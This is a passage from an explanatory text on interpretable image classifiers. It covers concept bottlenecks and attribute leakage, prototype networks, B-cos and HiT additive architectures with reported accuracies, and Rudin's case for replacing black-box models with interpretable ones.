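A concept bottleneck network applies the same idea to images by first turning the picture into a table. Koh and colleagues proposed the modern version in 2020. For bird photographs, one part of the network predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second part predicts the species from those attributes alone. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and see how the predicted species changes. In their tests, the best version named about 80 per cent of the birds correctly, two or three percentage points below an ordinary network. The method also requires someone to label the training pictures with the attributes.

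An attribute's value can carry information about more than that attribute. Suppose two species both have striped wings. The first part of the network could output 0.91 for "striped wing" on images of one species and 0.94 on images of the other, and the second part could learn to use the difference to tell them apart. A user would read both values as "yes, striped" without knowing that they also encode the species. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021. Rounding every attribute to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but it usually lowers accuracy.

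Even without leakage, the network may predict "striped wing" from the rest of the bird, because species with striped wings tend to have other features in common. The species prediction would then depend on the predicted attribute, as intended, even though the network hadn't used the wing to predict it. An analyst can check for this by repainting the wing in the image, as with any other image network.

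### Prototypes that match for the network

Prototype networks explain a prediction by showing similar examples. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a set of typical parts, called prototypes, for each class and links each one to a patch of a training image. It compares the regions of a new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The explanation takes the form "this wing looks like that wing".

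However, the network calculates similarity from its activations, while a person judges it from the pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that faint noise or JPEG compression could change which patches ProtoPNet scored as similar, even though a viewer would see hardly any difference. Two patches can also look alike to a person because both show a red wing, while the network matches them for their texture, and the explanation doesn't show which property the network used.

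The highlighted patch may not contain everything the network compared with the prototype. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* raises this objection to ProtoPFormer, a prototype model built on a vision transformer. A transformer's layers mix information from other parts of the image into each patch before the model compares it with a prototype.

### Networks that add up

B-cos networks keep the pixels as features but change the network's arithmetic so that it can be summarised exactly. An ordinary unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit rescales its weights to length 1 and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

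$$\text{output} = (\hat w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(\hat w, x)\big|^{B-1}$$

A unit responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the data. For a given photograph, the cosines between inputs and weights are fixed numbers, and the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixel values. Each pixel's score is its term in that sum, so the scores add up exactly to the output.

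Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't determine what would happen if a pixel changed. For example, a unit with $B = 2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 1 and an output of 1, and the two contributions are 0.36 and 0.64.

| Input | Its contribution | Fall in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Removing either input lowers the output by more than that input's contribution, because it also lowers the cosine that multiplies the other input. B-cos networks are not the only ones with an exact sum, since gradient times input also adds up to the output in an ordinary network that sets negative values to zero and has no constant terms. B-cos training also aligns the weights with the picture, which makes the maps clearer and more plausible. Showing that the maps are faithful takes further tests, such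 as deleting the concepts in the B-cos network of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues.

The Hindered Transformer (HiT), the network that *Disentangling Visual Transformers* presents, separates the patches instead. In an ordinary vision transformer, the patches exchange information in every layer. HiT processes each patch largely on its own, apart from averaging neighbouring patches at some points, and a single summary token collects a weighted sum of all patches in each layer. For a given class, the output is therefore a double sum:

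$$\text{output} = \sum_{\text{layers } l}\; \sum_{\text{patches } p} c_{l,p}$$

Adding up $c_{l,p}$ over the layers gives a heat map without a separate explanation method. On ImageNet, this map scored 0.57 on the insertion test, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM on the same network. But the weights in the sum depend on all the patches, so covering one patch also changes the contributions of the others. The maps also show where the decision was made but not which features the network used, a limitation stated in the paper.

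The next table compares the accuracies that *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports for the smaller versions of these networks. DeiT-S is an ordinary vision transformer.

| Network | ImageNet | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 83.0% | 92.4% |
| ProtoPFormer-S | – | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| HiT-S | 71.4% | 76.1% | 85.2% |
| B-cos-S | 69.2% | – | – |

Among the larger versions, HiT reached 75.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and B-cos 74.4, compared with 81.1 for DeiT and 83.6 for its successor, DeiT3. Separating the patches therefore reduces accuracy far more than using an additive model does on most tabular datasets. ProtoPFormer loses little or no accuracy, but it also lets patches mix more freely before the explanation stage than any other network in the table.

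A further experiment suggests that much of the accuracy of image networks comes from the same mixing that makes them hard to explain. When the researchers replaced the averaging of neighbouring patches in one version of HiT with a small convolution, which mixes them in a learned way, accuracy rose from 65.6 to 75.9 per cent, but the contributions no longer belonged to separate patches.

### Replace the black box, or explain it?

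Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation faithful to the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, which would then be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them. An auditor also has to check both the black box and its explanation, instead of a single model.

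Rudin disputes that black boxes are justified by their accuracy. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when a table's columns are meaningful and the data has been carefully prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, which was about as accurate as a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

One practical reply, from Kim and colleagues, is that replacing a working, high-performing model can be costly. An applicant whom a black box has rejected also needs a reason for that decision, which a different model can't supply. But these points concern existing systems. A bank choosing its next loan model can train an EBM alongside XGBoost, and if the two are equally accurate, it is hard to see what the bank gains by choosing XGBoost, which needs SHAP to explain its decisions.

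The reply is stronger for images. Rudin, who helped create ProtoPNet, offers prototype networks as evidence that interpretable models can work for images too. But only the last step of such a network is readable. As Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object, the layers that turn pixels into prototypes or concepts are still uninterpretable. An EBM starts from an income that the applicant can check against her payslip, whereas a concept bottleneck starts from "striped wing: 0.91", which a black box predicted, and someone has to find out what that number depends on.

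The readable last step can still be useful. Suppose a chest X-ray network reported "cloudy area in the left lung, 3 cm across" and an additive model estimated the risk of pneumonia from such findings. A radiologist could check each finding without understanding how the network arrived at it. She could measure the cloudy area herself and correct the number if it was wrong, which she can't do with a heat map. But this arrangement would fail if the network encoded the presence of the letter P on the X-ray in the decimals of the measurement, so the hospital would still have to cover the letter and run the network again to check for this.
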